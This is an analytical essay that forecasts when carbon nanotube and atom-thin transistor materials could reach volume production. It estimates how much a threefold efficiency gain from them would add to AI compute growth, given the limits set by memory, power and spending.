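Moore's law would traditionally have suggested a factor of eight. Even with infinitely fast transistors and no delays, the limit would be 1/0.26, or 3.8. The article also promotes a specialised design made with 12-nanometre technology, so a low estimate helps its argument. In tests on two older Nvidia GPUs, however, its model mostly predicted slightly more improvement than the researchers measured.

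According to the article's estimates, the cost of a transistor fell by 38% from the 12 to the 7 nanometre node, but by only 4% from 5 to 3. A new material would have to reverse that slowdown to lower the price of computation, and its first wafers would almost certainly cost more than silicon ones.

Memory has become a larger problem. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit arithmetic performance grew 32.5% a year faster than memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the supply of memory and advanced packaging, not logic chips, limited AI chip production in 2025. Better logic transistors would not have relieved either shortage.

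Improving memory and communication can also bring quick gains. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This favours the more modest use of new materials, which is to add layers that bring memory closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

### From laboratory to factory

The table compares the lead times of three changes that succeeded with those of two materials that have not yet reached volume production. "First demonstration" means the first transistor of roughly that kind, so choosing it involves some judgement.

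| Technology | First demonstration | Volume production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafnium-based gate insulator | About 1999 | 2007 | 8 |
| FinFET | 1998, with a forerunner in 1989 | 2011 | 13–22 |
| Stacked nanosheets | About 2003 | 2022 | 19 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1998 | None by 2026 | More than 28 |
| Single-layer molybdenum disulfide | 2011 | About 2041 in Imec's roadmap | About 30 |

Separate teams at Delft University of Technology and IBM reported the first nanotube transistors in 1998, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How We’ll Put a Carbon Nanotube Computer in Your Hand*. Researchers at Berkeley presented the modern FinFET the same year, and Intel was selling chips that used it little more than a decade later.

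All three successful changes kept silicon as the main channel material, so chipmakers could keep using their wafers, their doping methods and most of their equipment. Nanotubes would change the channel, the contacts and the doping all at once, so their lead time should be longer.

The time since a technology was first demonstrated is a poor guide to how much work remains, because it can sit in the laboratory until chipmakers need it. The time since a later milestone is more informative. IBM showed nanosheets at realistic dimensions in 2017, and Samsung began production five years later and TSMC eight years later. Nanotubes have not reached a comparable milestone, which would require dense arrays of both n-type and p-type transistors at a modern gate pitch. If they reached it in 2030 and then progressed as quickly as nanosheets, production would start between 2035 and 2038, so 2035 is optimistic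 but not absurd.

Atom-thin crystals came closer in June 2026 with the transistors from Imec, TSMC and ASML. If production took the same five to eight years, it would start between 2031 and 2034, much earlier than Imec's date of 2041. Imec's date seems more credible because manufacturers want to use silicon CFETs first.

### What happened to earlier forecasts?

In July 2014, IBM's researchers aimed to commercialise nanotube transistors by about 2020, according to bit-tech's *IBM aims for carbon nanotube transistors around 2020*. Wilfried Haensch, who led the project, expected progress in silicon to stall once features reached 5 nanometres. Fierce Network reports that he saw nanotubes as the only practical way to make transistors both smaller and faster.

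IBM took its date from the industry roadmap, which then placed the 5-nanometre generation in 2019. eeNews Europe's *IBM pledges nanotube transistor by 2020 or bust* describes a plan for transistors with about six tubes each, spaced 8 nanometres apart, and with a gate and contacts each about 10 nanometres long. IBM had chosen these dimensions by modelling an entire Power7 processor, and its simulations predicted chips five times as fast as silicon. At the time, the closest tube spacing IBM had published was 200 nanometres.

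The 5-nanometre generation arrived in 2020, almost on schedule, but with silicon channels and 19-nanometre gates. The Peking University group met part of IBM's nanotube plan that year by reaching 100 to 200 tubes per micrometre, an average spacing of 5 to 10 nanometres. Haensch had named purity and placement as the main problems, and both remain unsolved at the scale of a large chip. IBM was right about the difficulties but underestimated how long they would take to solve and how much further silicon could go.

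The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was more ambitious, predicting in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that three-dimensional lattices of nanotubes would be a common form of computing circuitry by 2019. eWeek later reported that he expected nanotubes and molecular computing to replace transistors after Moore's law ended. In 2019 the largest nanotube processor had fewer than 15,000 transistors. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) collected ratings of 105 of his predictions for that year, and more than half were rated strongly wrong. About half of his predictions for 2009 had been right.

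Kurzweil was wrong about the material, but his broader expectation that computing would keep improving by moving to a new form has held up better. AI accelerators replaced general-purpose processors as the main source of progress, and manufacturers now stack both memory and logic.

Later forecasts for nanotubes were also too optimistic. Peking University's Lian-Mao Peng had hoped to see them in chips by 2022, and DARPA's 3DSoC programme produced its complete chip almost four years after the programme was due to end. People working on a technology know it best but also have good reasons to be optimistic, and the few forecasts people still remember may not be typical. Even so, the record gives little support for confidently predicting a date before 2035.

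Forecasters have better evidence about silicon than about nanotubes. Imec's roadmap gives dimensions and dates for silicon through 2038, then names atom-thin crystals as the next channel material. Franklin, Hersam and Wong set targets for the purity and density a nanotube chip needs, which help measure progress but do not give a date. The superforecasters in Hadshar's report predicted the price of computation, which could fall without any new material. None of these is an expert survey or a prediction question about when nanotube chips will arrive, so estimates of that date depend mainly on lead times and judgement.

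A good prediction question would also specify the use. A memory chip with one layer of nanotubes could go on sale many years before a nanotube processor, but a question about "commercial nanotube chips" would cover both.

### A threefold gain in 2035 or 2041

Suppose a chip with a new channel material performs three times as many operations per joule as the best silicon chip of the same year. This is a generous assumption, because energy per operation fell 2.9-fold in the earlier example of how nanotubes might achieve a sevenfold better energy-delay product, and that example left out the long wires of a real processor.

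Suppose also that these chips take six years to go from none to all of the new AI chips sold, that memory keeps up, and that buyers have a fixed supply of electricity but enough money for the chips. The compute that new chips deliver from that electricity then triples over the six years, in addition to any progress in silicon. The average gain is

3^(1/6) ≈ 1.20

or 20% a year.

Six years is a reasonable guess. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, went from nothing to 79% of the spending in Epoch's data within five quarters, because TSMC already had the factories. A new material would need new equipment, and customers would first want to see that its chips lasted. Older chips would also stay in use. Epoch found that leading chips typically continue to train frontier models for 3.9 years after their release.

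The importance of the gain depends on how fast compute would grow anyway. The next table shows how long compute would take to triple without the new material.

| Growth without the new material | Rate per year | Time to triple |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute at its current rate | 5× | 8 months |
| Compute sold at its current rate | 2.5× | 14 months |
| Constant spending, with performance per dollar still improving by 49% | 1.49× | 2.8 years |
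| Constant power, with efficiency still improving by 40% | 1.4× | 3.3 years |
| Constant power, with silicon's slower progress after 2029 | 1.075× | 15 years |

The last row uses a 7% annual fall in energy per operation, in the middle of the 6–8% implied by IBM's nanostack projection.

At the current growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, compute sales would multiply by 244 over the material's six years of adoption, and the material would account for only a factor of three. But current growth rates cannot last until 2035. The chips in Epoch's data cost buyers $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about $240 billion a year. If spending grew 1.68-fold a year for ten years, it would reach $43 trillion a year, more than a third of what the world economy now produces.

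Electricity would run short too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the power draw of the AI chips sold so far at more than 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling. If that grew 1.8-fold a year for ten years, the chips alone would use about as much electricity as the whole world uses today. AI could make the economy grow much faster, which would raise these limits. Without that faster growth, compute growth will have slowed well before a new material is ready, and the lower rows of the table are more relevant.

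Even then, efficiency would improve by only about 29% a year during the six years of adoption, including silicon's slower progress, compared with the recent 40%. Afterwards the rate would fall back to about 7.5% unless the material itself kept improving. If the material arrived in 2035, operators with a fixed power supply would get three times as much computing from new chips bought in 2041 as from new silicon chips. If it arrived in 2041, they would not get that advantage until 2047.

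The result also depends on electricity being the limit. If money is the limit, efficiency is worth much less. At the 2023 prices used earlier, tripling an H100's efficiency would save $2,000 of its five-year cost of about $33,000, or 6%, and a slightly more expensive chip would cancel the saving.

Memory could also reduce the gain. In the language-model example from *Defying Moore*, tripling the speed of arithmetic without improving bandwidth or delays would make the whole task only 1.7 times as fast.

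### Why sceptics think it will come too late

Sceptics point out that AI companies can expand in other ways much sooner. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known site, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. Companies can plan, build and equip several such sites before a new transistor completes trial production.

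Building a factory takes longer. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and started volume production there at the end of 2024, using a process it was already running in Taiwan. A factory for a new material would have no existing factory to copy. Chipmakers would also have to risk tens of billions of dollars on it while customers were still competing for every silicon chip they could make.

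Forecasts of AI progress strengthen the sceptics' case. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, described AI systems that surpass the best human researchers within a few years. If something like this happens before 2030, these systems will run on silicon that is already in production or on a published roadmap. A material that arrives in 2035 would be too late to affect whether companies can build such systems, though it could still affect what they cost and how widely people use them.

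In 2024 Dally expected a tenfold improvement from number formats, sparsity and data movement, and a further 10- to 100-fold from more efficient models. He did not list better transistors among the sources of future gains. He said at NUS that chip architecture now brings more of the gains than manufacturing. Because Nvidia designs chips and does not manufacture them, one would expect him to see opportunities in design, but his breakdown of past gains supports his view.

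### Could AI shorten the wait?

Others expect AI to speed up materials research. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, about 380,000 of them likely to be stable. But transistor researchers already have enough candidate materials. They have known about nanotubes for more than 30 years and still have to solve problems with purity, placement, contacts and ageing.

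AI could help with those problems too. It could search for polymers that sort nanotubes more cleanly, use images of a wafer to find the causes of defects, and use the results of each experiment to choose the next. According to *Defying Moore*, designing an advanced chip and getting the first samples to work typically takes about 18 months, which AI might also shorten.

Physical work is harder to accelerate. As an illustration, suppose a new material needs 15 more years, divided equally between three stages, and AI speeds up the stages by different amounts.

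| Stage | Years without AI | Speed-up | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, simulation and design | 5 | 10× | 0.5 |
| Experiments and trial wafers | 5 | 2× | 2.5 |
| Ageing tests, equipment and factories | 5 | None | 5 |
| Total | 15 | | 8 |

On these assumptions, a material due in 2041 would arrive in 2034. Making the first stage instantaneous would save only another six months. For the material to arrive before 2030, AI would also have to speed up experiments and construction, perhaps with automated laboratories that test many wafers in parallel.

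Short ageing tests at high temperature may predict the lifetime of nanotube transistors less well than that of silicon ones. Better software can analyse the results, but somebody still has to run the tests long enough to learn how the transistors age, or find another way to accelerate the damage.

AI would also improve silicon chips. The same tools could help manufacturers stack silicon transistors, reduce defects and design better accelerators, and those improvements could reach customers without a change of material. A new material with a threefold advantage over the silicon of 2026 might have a much smaller advantage over the silicon of 2035.

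The better argument for a new material is that it becomes more valuable as the alternatives run out. In slides published by Stanford in 2026, John Hennessy says the first decade of specialised chips is near its end and most of the easy gains have been made. He says the industry now needs better technology, as well as new algorithms, models and architectures. If chips can become only ten times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits, improvement of 40% a year would reach that limit by about 2032. If the 200-fold limit is right, improvement could continue at that rate until about 2041.

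By then, a company with a fixed electricity supply might have few other ways to get more computation from it. Research also has to start long before the need is urgent. If a material takes 15 years to develop, a chipmaker that starts in 2035 will not have it until 2050.
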